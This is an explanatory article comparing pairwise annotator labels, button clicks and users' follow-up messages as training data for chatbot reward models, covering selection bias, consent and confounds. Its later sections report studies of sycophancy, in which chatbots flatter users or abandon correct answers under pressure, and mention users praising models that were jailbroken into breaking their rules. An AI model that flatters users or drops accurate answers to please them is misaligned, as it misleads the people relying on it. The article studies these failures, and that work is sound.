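# User Messages, Button Clicks and Pairwise Choices as Preference Data for Language Models

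## Pairwise choices, button clicks and user messages as training signals

Companies that run chatbots train their language models partly on evidence of what people prefer. They can pay annotators to compare two answers and choose the better one. They can put buttons under each answer, such as a thumbs up and a thumbs down, and log who clicks them. They can also examine users' replies, since users often respond to a bad answer by complaining, correcting it or asking again. All three can be used to train a reward model, whose builders must decide which kinds of data to collect and how much weight to give each.

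A reward model scores a response to a prompt. Developers train it on records of human preferences so that the score estimates how well people would like a response that no one has rated. They use these estimates in place of human ratings in the next stage of training, which needs far more ratings than people could supply. In that stage, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company gives the language model a prompt, has it write responses, rates them by its reward signals, and adjusts the model to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. A reward model can also pick among finished answers. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) had a chatbot write 20 candidate replies at each turn and kept the one that their scoring model ranked highest.

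Users see more of the kinds of answers the reward model scores highly, and those scores are only as good as the labels used to train it. If the people who gave the labels happened to favour answers with a friendly opening line, the reward model will score those answers higher.

### One bad formula, recorded three ways

In a hypothetical exchange, a user with a list of orders in Excel asks a chatbot for a formula that adds up the sales. The chatbot's formula uses QUERY, a function available in Google Sheets but not in Excel. The user pastes it in, sees an error and types "that gives an error, I need it per month". The user may also press the thumbs-down button under the answer.

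A pairwise label records which of two responses to the same prompt a person chose. Here, the company would show an annotator the request and two formulas, say the QUERY formula and a plain SUM over the sales column. If the annotator picked SUM, the record would contain the prompt, both formulas and the choice, but not whether the annotator tried either formula in Excel. It also could not show that SUM, too, falls short of what this user wanted, because the user mentioned months only afterwards.

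In button feedback, a user gives one response a single rating by clicking a thumb, a number of stars or a reaction icon such as a heart. A thumbs down here would leave the company with the prompt, the QUERY formula and one negative mark. The mark has some value because it comes from someone who actually had the problem, but nobody can tell from the click whether the error, the missing months or the chatbot's manner provoked it.

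The typed message contains more information, of two different kinds. "That gives an error" describes a fault that anyone using Excel would run into, while "I need it per month" adds a condition that the original request left out. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) mentions a similar case, in which a user asks for a pasta recipe and later objects that it should be vegan. The objection is real feedback, but it doesn't show that everyone who asks for pasta wants it vegan. For the same reason, the complaint about the error is safer to train on than the remark about months.

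### Message sentiment and message feedback

Message sentiment is the positive or negative feeling expressed in a user's text, whatever the feeling is about. Message feedback is what the text states or implies about the model's previous response. If a user replies "that gives an error, I need it per month" to a formula the chatbot wrote, the sentiment is close to neutral but the feedback is clearly negative. "I'm so upset about my exam" expresses strong feeling but doesn't evaluate the chatbot. A company that used sentiment as its label would fail to penalize the broken formula, and would penalize whatever the chatbot had written just before the student mentioned the exam.

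*EmoWOZ* (Feng, Lubis and colleagues, 2021) uses this distinction to label more than 83,000 user messages from dialogues in which people looked up information or made reservations. It sorts emotions by their cause as well as by whether they are positive or negative. A user who dislikes the system's suggestion is labelled "dissatisfied", while one who has just been robbed and wants the police is labelled "fearful". Both emotions are negative, but only the dissatisfied user is unhappy with the system.

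Flat complaints like the one about the formula turn up in real logs too. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) describes someone who asked ChatGPT for an Instagram bio for an Apple Watch shop, marked the answer as dissatisfying and typed "SHORTER". *Stupid robot, I want to speak to a human!* (Hernandez Caralt, Sekulić and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a customer who could only come to an appointment after 6 pm because of work. The booking system ignored this and proposed the next free slot. Three annotators marked which users were frustrated in 555 conversations from that company's systems. The company's existing detector, which looked for insults, swear words and words for negative emotions, caught 1% of the frustrated conversations. A general sentiment model given only the last message caught 58%, but roughly half of its alarms were false.

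The gap between tone and satisfaction is also large in customer support, if a vendor's own figures are right. In *What sentiment analysis can't see*, Potteiger (2026) used GPT-5.4 to label the tone of 70,450 support conversations and, with a separate prompt, to estimate how satisfied each customer was. Tone and estimated satisfaction disagreed in 44% of conversations, mostly because customers who sounded neutral or negative were rated as satisfied. The opposite also happened, as when one customer stayed civil, thanked the agent and then gave the lowest rating. However, the 44% only compares two outputs of a language model, and Potteiger's employer, Dimension Labs, runs the platform that produced the labels. The 3,911 conversations that customers rated themselves are a better test. Neither measure was a strong proxy for those ratings, but estimated satisfaction correlated with them more closely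 (0.47) than tone did (0.36).

Message feedback comes in several types. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, work with five:

- praise for the response
- a rephrased version of the earlier request
- notice that the response was wrong, with no correction
- notice that it was wrong, with a correction
- a request for information that the response left out

They also separate the polarity of feedback from its content. One of their examples is "Could you label y-axis in this plot?", a polite question which implies that the y-axis had no label. Its polarity is negative and its content is the missing label. The spreadsheet message fits best under an error with a correction. If only its polarity were kept, it would carry no more information than a thumbs down.

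Some unhappy users leave no such trace. Saito and colleagues studied 824 messages to ChatGPT, 17.8% of which came right after a response the user had reported as dissatisfying, and tried to identify those messages. Their best methods reached an area under the precision-recall curve of about 33%, compared with 17.8% for random guessing. The sample is small (107 conversations) and better classifiers may do better, but part of the difficulty is probably that dissatisfied users sometimes carry on without complaint.

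### Comparing the three sources

| | Pairwise label | Button feedback | Message feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives it | Usually a paid annotator | A user | A user |
| Did the person mean to rate? | Yes | Usually | Usually not |
| Is there another response to compare? | Yes | No | No |
| How much the label carries | Which of two responses is better | Polarity | Polarity, often the fault, sometimes the fix |
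| What it costs | Annotators' time | Little per click, some of the user's patience | Nothing extra for the user, then the work of interpretation |

It matters who gives the label, because annotators and users judge responses under different conditions. The annotators behind most reward models follow written guidelines, and Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, argue that their judgments may not reflect what ordinary users care about. But an annotator with Google Sheets open would see the QUERY formula work, and annotators have time to check claims that users might take on trust. Pairwise labels can also come from people who aren't paid staff. OpenAI collects side-by-side preferences from users when it tests a new model, and on the public website Chatbot Arena, people ask two anonymous models a question and rank the answers. Arena visitors are not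 quite ordinary users, though, because they come to evaluate models.

Annotators know they are giving an opinion, and people who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down usually do too. A user who types "that gives an error" after trying a suggested formula wants one that works. Such a message is less likely to be written with the company in mind, but it doesn't explicitly rate the response, so someone has to infer a rating from it.

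The label on a pair is relative. An annotator who has to choose between two broken formulas will still pick one, and the resulting record looks just like one that compares a good formula with a bad one. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how annotators at Meta who check whether a chatbot stays in character write a better response themselves when both candidates fail. Pairs also give the company control over the comparison. Nie and colleagues filter out pairs according to, among other things, how far the two responses differ in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model does not simply learn to score responses by these counts. Clicks and messages concern a single response, so a thumbs down on the QUERY formula does not show whether SUM would have done any better. They can still serve as training data. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained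 a reward model without preference pairs, using users' follow-up messages sorted into four levels from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction, though this required a different training objective from the usual one for pairs.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured how much information a label carries. They took good answers to hard questions and had a model damage them slightly. In one example, the model removed a condition from a database command, so the command would delete every user instead of only the inactive ones. The same model wrote three comments on each damaged answer: one that explained the fix, one that named the problem and one that said only that something was wrong. That model (the large one in the table below) and a smaller one then tried to repair the answers with or without a comment.

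| Comment given | Large model: answers repaired | Small model: answers repaired |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Something is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

A thumbs down corresponds to the bare notice that something is wrong. The spreadsheet message falls somewhere between naming the problem and giving the fix, since the user reports an error without knowing its cause. For the small model, the full fix helped about three times as much as the bare notice. These figures probably overstate how much real messages help, because the model that wrote the comments knew exactly where the damage was, and users often do not. The comments were also used to revise an answer on the spot, not to train a reward model. Liu and colleagues got mixed results when they trained language models on answers rewritten to address real users'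 complaints. A pairwise label does not identify a fault, but it does include a second response that someone thought better, which neither a click nor a complaint provides.

Peng and colleagues note that preference pairs take substantial annotation effort, and Pang and colleagues say they turned to users' conversations partly to avoid that expense. Clicks cost the company almost nothing once the button exists, but they take some effort from users. Pang and colleagues suspect that many users do not want this burden, and Liu and colleagues add that asking for ratings can be disruptive. Users send messages anyway, but the company then has the expense of working out what they mean. Peng and colleagues ran a large language model over the logs to classify each follow-up, then corrected some of its labels in further passes.

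### In what sense a click is clean

Unlike messages, clicks can be stored without anyone having to interpret them, since a thumbs down is negative and a heart is positive. Han and colleagues chose heart reactions as the signal for a reward model at Meta partly because they were easy to interpret, and also because they were plentiful and correlated with users coming back. Two engineers will read the same click in the same way, but the click may not match what the user thought of the answer.

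*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) uses separate variables for the feedback the company observes, the user's real preference, and whether the user gives feedback at all. In the spreadsheet exchange, the user's preference is negative. If the user presses thumbs down, the observed feedback matches that preference. If the user only types a reply, the button log is blank, as it would be for a satisfied user who never touches the buttons.

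A missing click is often treated as a label too. Han and colleagues labelled every response with a heart 1 and every response without one 0. Only about 0.1% of messages in their data had a heart, so the zeros must include many answers that people were happy with. Han and colleagues do not claim that hearts measure true satisfaction, and they warn that a reward model built on hearts alone would mainly capture positive tone. OpenAI likewise reports that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, although a thumbs down usually means something went wrong. It suspects that this tendency towards agreeable answers contributed to a GPT-4o update that it had to withdraw.

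The spreadsheet message is harder to interpret, because someone has to decide whether it is feedback, whether it is negative, and which half of it applies to other users. But the company could check the claim "that gives an error" by pasting the formula into Excel, which it couldn't do with a thumbs down.

A company can combine these sources. Nie and colleagues used annotators' preferences as the main reward and supplemented it with user signals, because the signals stayed noisy even after heavy filtering, while the company could control the quality and mix of the preference data. Han and colleagues trained one reward model on hearts and separate ones on annotators' pairs. In practice, most builders have to decide how many annotator hours to buy, and whether clicks or messages from their own users would add something that annotators can't, with an acceptable level of error.

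## Estimating how many labels each source gives and whose they are

A company can get more pairwise labels by paying for more annotator hours, because nearly every pair it hands out yields a choice. It has much less control over the number of clicks and messages, which depends on how many users bother to react. The users who react may also differ from those who don't.

### How often messages contain feedback

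Published estimates are far apart. Peng and colleagues took 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a collection of conversations that people shared in return for free access to OpenAI's models, and had a language model sort them. About 82% were neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive. Liu and colleagues labelled every user message after the first in 108 conversations, some from WildChat and some from LMSYS-Chat-1M, which comes from the Chatbot Arena website. They found feedback in most of these messages:

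| Position of the user's message | WildChat: messages with feedback | LMSYS: messages with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 30 of 34 | 43 of 74 |
| Third | 24 of 30 | 26 of 32 |
| Fourth | 26 of 29 | 13 of 17 |
| Fifth or later | 85 of 86 | 24 of 25 |

Much of the gap comes from what each team counts as feedback. Suppose a user receives a working SUM formula and writes "can you split that by month?" Liu and colleagues count this as negative feedback because it asks for something the response left out. Peng and colleagues told their classifier to accept only strong, explicit evidence and to treat a follow-up question without clear cues as neutral. Mild cases like this one are common. In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) defined the five types of feedback that Liu and colleagues use, and found 101 instances in 223 LMSYS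 conversations. Of these, 61 were rephrased requests or requests for missing information, in 31 the user told the model it was wrong, and 9 were praise.

How labels are defined can greatly change the count, as Peng and colleagues' data show. In their first sample, about one in 18 non-neutral messages was positive. For the training data, they added a category for users who build on an answer with interest, let the classifier put some ambiguous follow-ups there if the answer looked good, and searched the neutral messages for more signs of approval. By their figures, roughly three in ten of the final labels were positive.

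The conversations differ too. Liu and colleagues took their LMSYS conversations from those in which Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend had already found feedback, so they are of little use for estimating how common feedback is. The 34 WildChat conversations were chosen at random, but they were long, and almost half of the labelled messages came fifth or later. People often continue a conversation because they haven't yet got what they want, so late messages are a poor guide to the average message.

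Finally, Liu and colleagues read whole conversations, while Peng and colleagues gave their classifier only the latest exchange. Automatic methods miss some feedback. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend's method found 58 of the 101 cases they had labelled by hand. Peng and colleagues also dropped queries of fewer than five words, which may have removed short replies such as "thanks" or "wrong". Neither team tried the other's definition on its own messages, so nobody knows how much each difference contributes. A company that wants only explicit reactions can reasonably plan on a rate closer to 18% than to Liu and colleagues' figures.

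Even that is 18% of follow-ups, and many answers get no follow-up. Only about a third of the million conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M went beyond the first answer.

### How often users click

*Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) measured both clicks and message sentiment among 372 developers at Google who used an internal coding assistant over nine weeks. The developers clicked thumbs up or thumbs down on about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. A language model found positive or negative sentiment in about 8% of turns, more than 13 times as many. Some of that sentiment may not have been about the assistant's answer, although the researchers scored only messages that followed an answer and tried to remove pasted error logs, which the model tended to read as negative. Only 32 turns had both a click and a message with clear sentiment, so the two signals mostly covered different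 answers.

Users of BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot that Meta opened to the public in 2022, clicked more often. According to *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023), they gave a thumbs up to 2.6% of its messages and a thumbs down to 2.2%. An earlier report, *BlenderBot 3* (2022), gives 4.0% likes and about 3% dislikes for the largest version. People trying out a research demo may be more willing to rate it than people using a chatbot to get work done.

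OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to publish what share of ChatGPT's or Claude's answers get a click, but Anthropic has released the split between thumbs up and thumbs down. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 563,612 thumbs ratings of Claude, of which 79.8% were positive. They drew nearly the same number of ratings from each full month, so their totals can't be used to estimate how often people click.

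| Product | Signal | How often | Positive or negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | Explicit message feedback | 18% of follow-ups | 1 positive to 17 negative |
| Google's coding assistant | Message sentiment | 8% of turns | 1 positive to 7 negative |
| Google's coding assistant | Thumbs | 0.6% of turns | Not reported |
| BlenderBot 3 | Thumbs | 4.8% of its messages | 54% up |
| Meta chatbot studied by Han and colleagues | Heart reactions | 0.1% of messages | Positive only |
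| Claude | Thumbs | Not published | 80% up |

At these rates, a million answers would yield roughly 1,000 hearts, 6,000 thumbs in a product like Google's assistant, or 48,000 in one like BlenderBot. The published click rates differ by a factor of almost 50, so a builder with its own logs should use those instead.

Many users may click at least once even when few answers get a click. For BlenderBot, 31% of users gave at least one thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In a survey reported in *Constraining Participation* (2024), 400 of 526 respondents said they had given thumbs feedback at some point, and 152 said they had written feedback. The survey relies on people's memories, but its results are consistent with many users clicking occasionally.

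Feedback in messages is mostly negative in these data, while Claude's thumbs ratings are more often positive. The products and users differ, so part of the difference may not come from the channel. But Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend plausibly explain the negative feedback in messages by noting that a correction may get the user a better answer, while thanks gets them nothing. A builder therefore cannot treat the share of positive labels in either source as the share of satisfied users.

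### How selection bias can reverse a ranking

The share of positive labels could misstate the share of satisfied users and still rank responses correctly. Whether it does depends on selection bias, the distortion that arises when the people or occasions that produce labels differ from those that don't. In an invented example, 10,000 users see response A and another 10,000 see response B. Satisfied users who click always choose thumbs up, and dissatisfied users who click always choose thumbs down.

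| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 8,000 (80%) | 7,000 (70%) |
| Thumbs up | 40 (0.5% of them click) | 35 (0.5% of them click) |
| Dissatisfied users | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Thumbs down | 60 (3% of them click) | 30 (1% of them click) |
| Share of clicks that are thumbs up | 40% | 54% |

A satisfies more people, but B has the better clicks. The reversal happens because A's dissatisfied users are three times as likely to click as B's. Perhaps A fails with an error that stops people's work, while B fails by being vague, which annoys them less. The general relation is:

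thumbs up ÷ thumbs down = (satisfied users ÷ dissatisfied users) × (click rate of the satisfied ÷ click rate of the dissatisfied)

For A this gives 4 × 1/6, or about 0.67 thumbs up for every thumbs down. For B it gives 2.33 × 1/2, or about 1.17. If the second factor were the same for both responses, satisfaction estimated from clicks would be inaccurate, but A would still rank above B. The ranking can be wrong when some kinds of answer lead people to click more than others do. More users would not correct it, since even with ten million, the share of clicks that are thumbs up would still be 40% for A and 54% for B.

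Trends over time have the same weakness. The monthly share of thumbs up in Sharma and colleagues' data rose from 72.8% in December 2024 to 83.7% in July 2025. Claude may have improved, but the mix of people and tasks behind the ratings was also changing. The share of ratings that concerned software development fell over the period, and the researchers suggest that as models get better, fewer people may click to report basic failures.

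### Users who leave without writing

Satisfied users are often missing from text feedback. Someone whose formula works can paste it into the spreadsheet and close the chat, while someone whose formula fails has a reason to write back. Suppose a formula works for 9,000 of 10,000 people, 2% of those 9,000 say thanks, and 40% of the other 1,000 complain. The log then holds 180 positive messages and 400 negative ones, so only 31% of the feedback is positive even though the formula worked for 90% of users.

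Now suppose a second formula works for only 8,000 people, but the answer ends with "Did that work?" and 10% of the satisfied users reply that it did. If 40% of the others complain, as before, the log contains 800 positive and 800 negative messages. The worse formula now looks better because the question prompted satisfied users to reply.

Users who give no feedback may still be dissatisfied. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend examined an older annotated sample of 100 conversations with a 2019 chatbot. The sample contained 48 chatbot errors but only 11 pieces of feedback. About a third of the conversations with Google's coding assistant had a single user message, and we can't tell from the logs which of those developers had what they needed and which gave up.

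Feedback also comes disproportionately from certain conversations. Nam and colleagues found that conversations with negative sentiment averaged about 10 turns, compared with about 4 for neutral ones, so a company that samples messages at random will draw more from each negative conversation. Liu and colleagues scored the prompts behind 1,000 instances of praise in WildChat and found that they called for creativity far more often than random prompts did (0.55 against 0.24) and for technical accuracy less often (0.13 against 0.22). In LMSYS, many of the prompts that led to praise were attempts to get a model to break its own rules, and the users were pleased when it did. A reward model trained on such praise would learn a good deal about creative tasks but little about technical ones, and it might learn to reward harmful answers.

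### Three partial remedies

The most direct remedy is to ask a random sample of users for a rating instead of waiting for volunteers. People can still ignore the question, but showing it to everyone in the sample may bring the response rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users closer together. If 30% of satisfied users and 40% of dissatisfied users answered, A would get 75% positive ratings and B 64%, which is the right order. Because the question interrupts users, a company might ask it after only one answer in a hundred. If a third of those asked reply, the company gets about 3,300 ratings per million answers. That is enough to check whether clicks rank responses correctly, but probably too few to replace clicks as training data.

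A second method keeps the same buttons and weights each click by the inverse of the probability that such a user would click. A satisfied user in the example has a 0.5% chance of clicking, so each thumbs up represents 200 people. Each thumbs down represents about 33 people for A and 100 for B. With these weights, A's 40 thumbs up and 60 thumbs down become 8,000 satisfied and 2,000 dissatisfied users. These totals match the true numbers, as do the weighted totals for B.

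A real company doesn't know these probabilities. It can see that 1% of A's users clicked, but not that the rate was 0.5% among the satisfied and 3% among the dissatisfied, because it doesn't know which of the silent users were satisfied. If it gives all of A's clicks the same weight, their share of thumbs up stays at 40%. Estimates based on device, country or topic help only to the extent that these factors explain why dissatisfied users click more. Ratings from a random sample can supply the missing information, so the first two remedies work better together. Very rare clicks also get very large weights, so a few accidental ones can distort the result.

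The third remedy is to limit how many labels any one person can contribute. Otherwise a few users who rate everything, or who argue with the chatbot for hours, could dominate the data. Peng and colleagues provide indirect support for a cap. They built two series of training sets, equal in size, but one with ten times as many users as the other. The reward models trained on more users consistently scored higher on a standard benchmark. They did not test a cap, however, and a cap cannot add labels from people who never react. It would also change nothing in the example of A and B, where every user clicks at most once.

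### Consent and opt-outs

Users also decide whether a company may train on their conversations. According to *How your data is used to improve model performance* (last updated March 2026), OpenAI trains ChatGPT on people's conversations unless they opt out. OpenAI's guide to consumer data excludes temporary chats from training, and different rules apply to business accounts. Claude has a "Model Improvement" setting, but Anthropic excludes incognito chats even when that setting is on, according to *Is my data used for model training?* (November 2025 version).

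Clicking thumbs up or thumbs down can share the whole conversation as well as the rating. OpenAI can train on the entire conversation after such a click even if the user has opted out of training, according to its help page on the use of data and its *Data Controls FAQ*. Anthropic also stores the entire conversation when someone clicks either button in Claude. For developers who use OpenAI's API, the account owner must first turn on feedback sharing. According to OpenAI, a developer who then clicks thumbs down in the testing tool gets the option to share the conversation up to that point, including any uploaded files.

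Under these rules, clicks and messages come from different groups of users. Suppose 20% of ChatGPT's users opt out, and all users click in 1% of their conversations. The opted-out users would then supply 20% of the conversations with clicks but only about 0.25% of all the conversations available for training. Their complaints and corrections would appear in the message data only when they also clicked in the same conversation. In practice they may click less than other users if they know what the button submits. None of these companies reports how many people opt out or how their conversations differ, but people with confidential work or private problems have an obvious reason to opt out or to use temporary and incognito chats.

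A company could give more weight to consenting users who resemble those who opted out, but this is a weak remedy because it assumes that the two groups react alike. Asking opted-out users for ratings would bring in their views, but if a rating releases the whole conversation, the company should tell them so when it asks.

Retention rules can narrow the sample further. Sharma and colleagues wanted to trace how people's use of Claude changed over a year, but Anthropic deletes ordinary conversations too soon for that. They had to use conversations that people had rated, which Anthropic keeps longer.

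## Working out what a click or a message is a reaction to

Even if all users reacted equally often, a company would still have to work out what each reaction was about. A thumbs down can follow a wrong answer or a correct one that the user didn't want to hear. Anything other than response quality that changes a label is a confound. Some confounds act like label noise and average out over many labels, but others consistently push labels in one direction, so collecting more labels doesn't remove them. For example, if people prefer answers that agree with them, additional clicks will still favor agreement.

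### What the person was trying to do

A paid annotator answers a stated question. A company might ask which of two responses has the formula more likely to work in Excel, and instruct annotators in its guidelines to test both formulas and ignore how friendly the wording is. If annotators keep choosing the friendlier response, the company can give the same pair to more people, ask for their reasons and rewrite the guidelines. The labels may still differ from what users want, but the company knows what question the annotators were asked.

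Nobody tells users what a thumbs up means, so one person may press it because a formula the model suggested worked, and another because the explanation was clear, even though they never tried the formula. In the Claude data that Sharma and colleagues analysed, each rating applies to a whole conversation, so a thumbs up on a conversation with ten answers doesn't show which of them the user liked.

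A user who types a reply is usually trying to get the task done. This makes messages good evidence of faults, because someone who wants a working formula gains nothing by inventing an error. But messages don't measure an answer's overall quality well, because a user who has reported an error has no reason to add that the rest was excellent.

Companies can find out more by asking users what was wrong with an answer. In *Understanding Users’ Dissatisfaction with ChatGPT Responses*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) had 107 people identify disappointing answers in their own ChatGPT conversations and choose from seven kinds of fault, including misread intent, false information, refusal, and poor format or tone. Across the 511 cases they reported, misread intent was the most common fault, but participants rated false information as the most serious. A company that only counted thumbs down would therefore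 give the most weight to a fault that users minded less. The proportions have probably changed since those early versions of ChatGPT.

### Messages about something else

A message such as "I'm so upset about my exam" can lead to a negative label on a good answer. Mood can also distort a real complaint. A user under pressure may call a formula "useless" because it leaves out one column, but on a quiet day the same user might just ask for the column. A scheme with several levels of satisfaction, like the one Peng and colleagues used, could give these two messages different labels even though the fault is the same.

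Politeness varies between people and probably between cultures. One user writes "Thank you, this is very helpful. Could you perhaps look at the March total again?" Another writes "March is wrong." Both report the same error, but a classifier that treated thanks as approval would give them opposite labels. If speakers of one language soften their complaints more than speakers of another, the chatbot will appear to work better in the first language. A company could test for this by taking answers it knows to be wrong and comparing how often the classifier labels users' replies as negative in each language.

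Sarcasm can make a complaint look like praise. "Great, now every cell says #NAME?" sounds positive to someone who doesn't know that Excel shows this error when it doesn't recognize a function. "Brilliant, thanks" after the same formula doesn't contain even that clue. If the user then asks for the formula again, the thanks was probably sarcastic, but if they leave, there is no way to tell from the log.

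Users also change their requests. If a user receives a correct monthly total and writes "actually, make it quarterly", a reviewer can often tell from just the original request and the answer that the request changed. The reviewer should still read the earlier conversation, in case the user had mentioned quarters there.

Some complaints are about an earlier response. A user might write "the totals from the start are still wrong" just after the chatbot has drawn a good chart. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that users sometimes want to revise an earlier response, but they assigned all feedback to the most recent one, so the chart would get the negative label.

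Vague prompts are harder to deal with. If a user has one column for units and another for revenue and types "add it up", the chatbot may reasonably add the units, only for the user to reply "no, the other one". The prompt is partly at fault, but a better response might have asked which column the user meant. A label based on that reply therefore partly reflects the chatbot's behavior and partly how the user writes. Pairwise labels largely avoid this problem because both responses answer the same prompt.

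Kim and colleagues found that people who knew little about language models were more often disappointed by answers that were too general or unoriginal, so a product used mainly by beginners may collect more of these complaints. When disappointed, these people often sent the same prompt again or did nothing. Two companies could therefore run the same model and see different amounts of negative feedback.

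### Refusals and jailbreaks

A user might ask a chatbot how to get into a former partner's email account and, when it declines, type "you're useless". Filtering out messages caused by a stray mood or a changed request would not remove this one, because it is a sincere reaction to the response. A reward model trained on it could learn to give proper refusals low scores. Peng and colleagues added a step to correct refusal labels before they trained WildReward.

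The opposite error is to reward the chatbot when a user praises it for breaking its own rules. Some LMSYS users gave such praise after getting past the chatbot's restrictions, which is called a jailbreak.

Liu and colleagues looked for these confounds in the prompts and responses that came before users' feedback. They drew samples of 1,000 prompts from each dataset and scored their toxicity with an automated tool. They also scored prompt quality on criteria such as how specific and complex the request was. To find refusals, they grouped responses with similar text.

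| | LMSYS | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of prompts followed by praise | Slightly above random prompts | Slightly above random prompts |
| Toxicity of prompts followed by negative feedback | Slightly above random prompts | No clear difference |
| Quality of prompts followed by praise | Lowest of the three groups | Highest of the three groups |
| Quality of prompts followed by negative feedback | Slightly below random prompts | No clear difference |
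| Responses that were refusals | About 2.5% | Under 1% |

The higher toxicity before praise fits the examples Liu and colleagues read, in which users praised the model for answering inappropriate requests it might have refused. The difference is small, but toxic language is an imperfect measure of harmful requests. A polite question about breaking into an email account would score low, and a crude joke that hurts nobody could score high. So we can't tell from the toxicity scores how much of the praise followed harmful answers.

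The results for prompt quality differed between the two datasets. In WildChat, users may have been praising good answers to detailed, difficult requests. The low scores in LMSYS came partly from jailbreak attempts. A company whose customers use a chatbot for work would probably see results closer to WildChat's, but it would need to check its own logs.

Refusals can explain only a little of the negative feedback. Liu and colleagues did not find them meaningfully more common before negative feedback than before praise or in random turns. They made up less than 3% of responses in every group, so excluding them would remove less than 3% of the negative labels. The samples may have been too small to show a modest difference, since 2.5% of 1,000 responses is only 25 refusals. Grouping responses by similar text may also miss answers that help with part of a request and decline the rest.

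Even a rare confound can matter for a particular kind of request. If users objected to most refusals to help break into accounts, most of the labels on those responses would wrongly mark a good refusal as bad, however small their share of the whole dataset. For this reason, a company can review the labels on refusals separately. It should not assume that the chatbot was right each time, since some refusals are mistakes and users are right to complain about them.

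### Agreement and flattery

Suppose a user insists that sales rose in March, and the chatbot points out that one large order appears twice in the sheet. The correction is accurate and could save the user embarrassment, but the user may still press thumbs down. Congratulating the user on a good month might have got a thumbs up. A model that learns to congratulate users when it should correct them is sycophantic.

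In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how people rate replies that take their side, using three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a personal dispute in which people on Reddit had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that took either their side or the other person's. In all three, participants rated the quality of the approving replies about 9 to 15% higher.

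One of the experiments also varied the tone, so that some replies sounded warm and human and others neutral and machine-like. Tone did not significantly affect the quality ratings, so people seem to have rewarded the approval itself. The higher ratings did not mean the advice served them better, since approving replies left participants more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologize or repair the relationship.

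Because every reply in these experiments either approved or disapproved, the ratings don't show whether people rewarded approval or punished disapproval. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of one chatbot. The researchers told one to put accuracy first, one to be mildly sycophantic and one to be strongly sycophantic, and left the fourth unchanged. They first tested all four on factual questions, with a simulated user who kept pushing for a wrong answer. Then 200 people each discussed topics such as a four-day working week with one version and rated that version out of five.

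| Version | Correct after pressure | Respect | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 81.9% | 3.66 | 3.76 | 3.73 |
| Ordinary | 59.6% | Higher | 4.41 | 4.26 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 4.47 | Higher | No significant difference reported |

In the table, "higher" means significantly above the accuracy-first version. Making the chatbot more sycophantic than usual did not significantly improve any of the three ratings over the ordinary version. But the ordinary version was already quite agreeable, matching the user's stated view between 72% and 80% of the time on three sets of questions where a neutral model would do so about half the time. The result therefore may not mean that people mostly marked the chatbot down for disagreeing.

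Naveed and Fain's results show that ratings from such conversations could lead a company to choose a version that gives up correct answers more easily. The results don't show that anyone preferred a false answer to a true one, because Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval in different tasks. They also did not vary tone separately from agreement, so participants may have disliked the accurate version's tone.

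People may favour approval more strongly when they can compare chatbots directly. In an experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then chose which one to continue with. The sycophantic one won 54.6% of the choices, compared with a third expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely than other participants to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. A company that recorded only the choices could not detect this difference.

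Pairwise labels therefore don't remove sycophancy, though guidelines and fact-checking can reduce it. To measure how much remains, a company can write prompts in which the user states a false belief, pair a polite correction with an equally polite answer that agrees, and see how often annotators choose the correction. Comparing users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of the same two answers would show whether clicks are more vulnerable to sycophancy than annotators' choices. Companies have a practical reason to run this test, because OpenAI suspects that user feedback contributed to GPT-4o's sycophancy.

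### Length, formatting and tone

People who compare two answers can also be swayed by how they look. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, tried to separate this influence from the quality of the models. Chatbot Arena ranks models with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each one a strength and predicts each vote from the difference between the two strengths. Li and colleagues added the difference in style:

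probability that answer A wins = σ(strength of model A − strength of model B + style weight × style difference)

Here σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. For length, they defined the style difference as:

(length of A − length of B) ÷ (length of A + length of B)

They measured length in tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. A 40-token answer against a 20-token one gives a difference of 0.33, while a 520-token answer against a 500-token one gives only 0.02, although both gaps are 20 tokens. If the style weight were 1 (an invented figure), an answer twice as long as the other would win about 58% of votes even if the two models were equally strong.

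Li and colleagues used the votes to estimate how much an answer's length and its numbers of headings, bold passages and lists affected voters' choices. Length mattered most. Once they controlled for style, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose. The two smaller models had apparently owed some of their success to the style of their answers.

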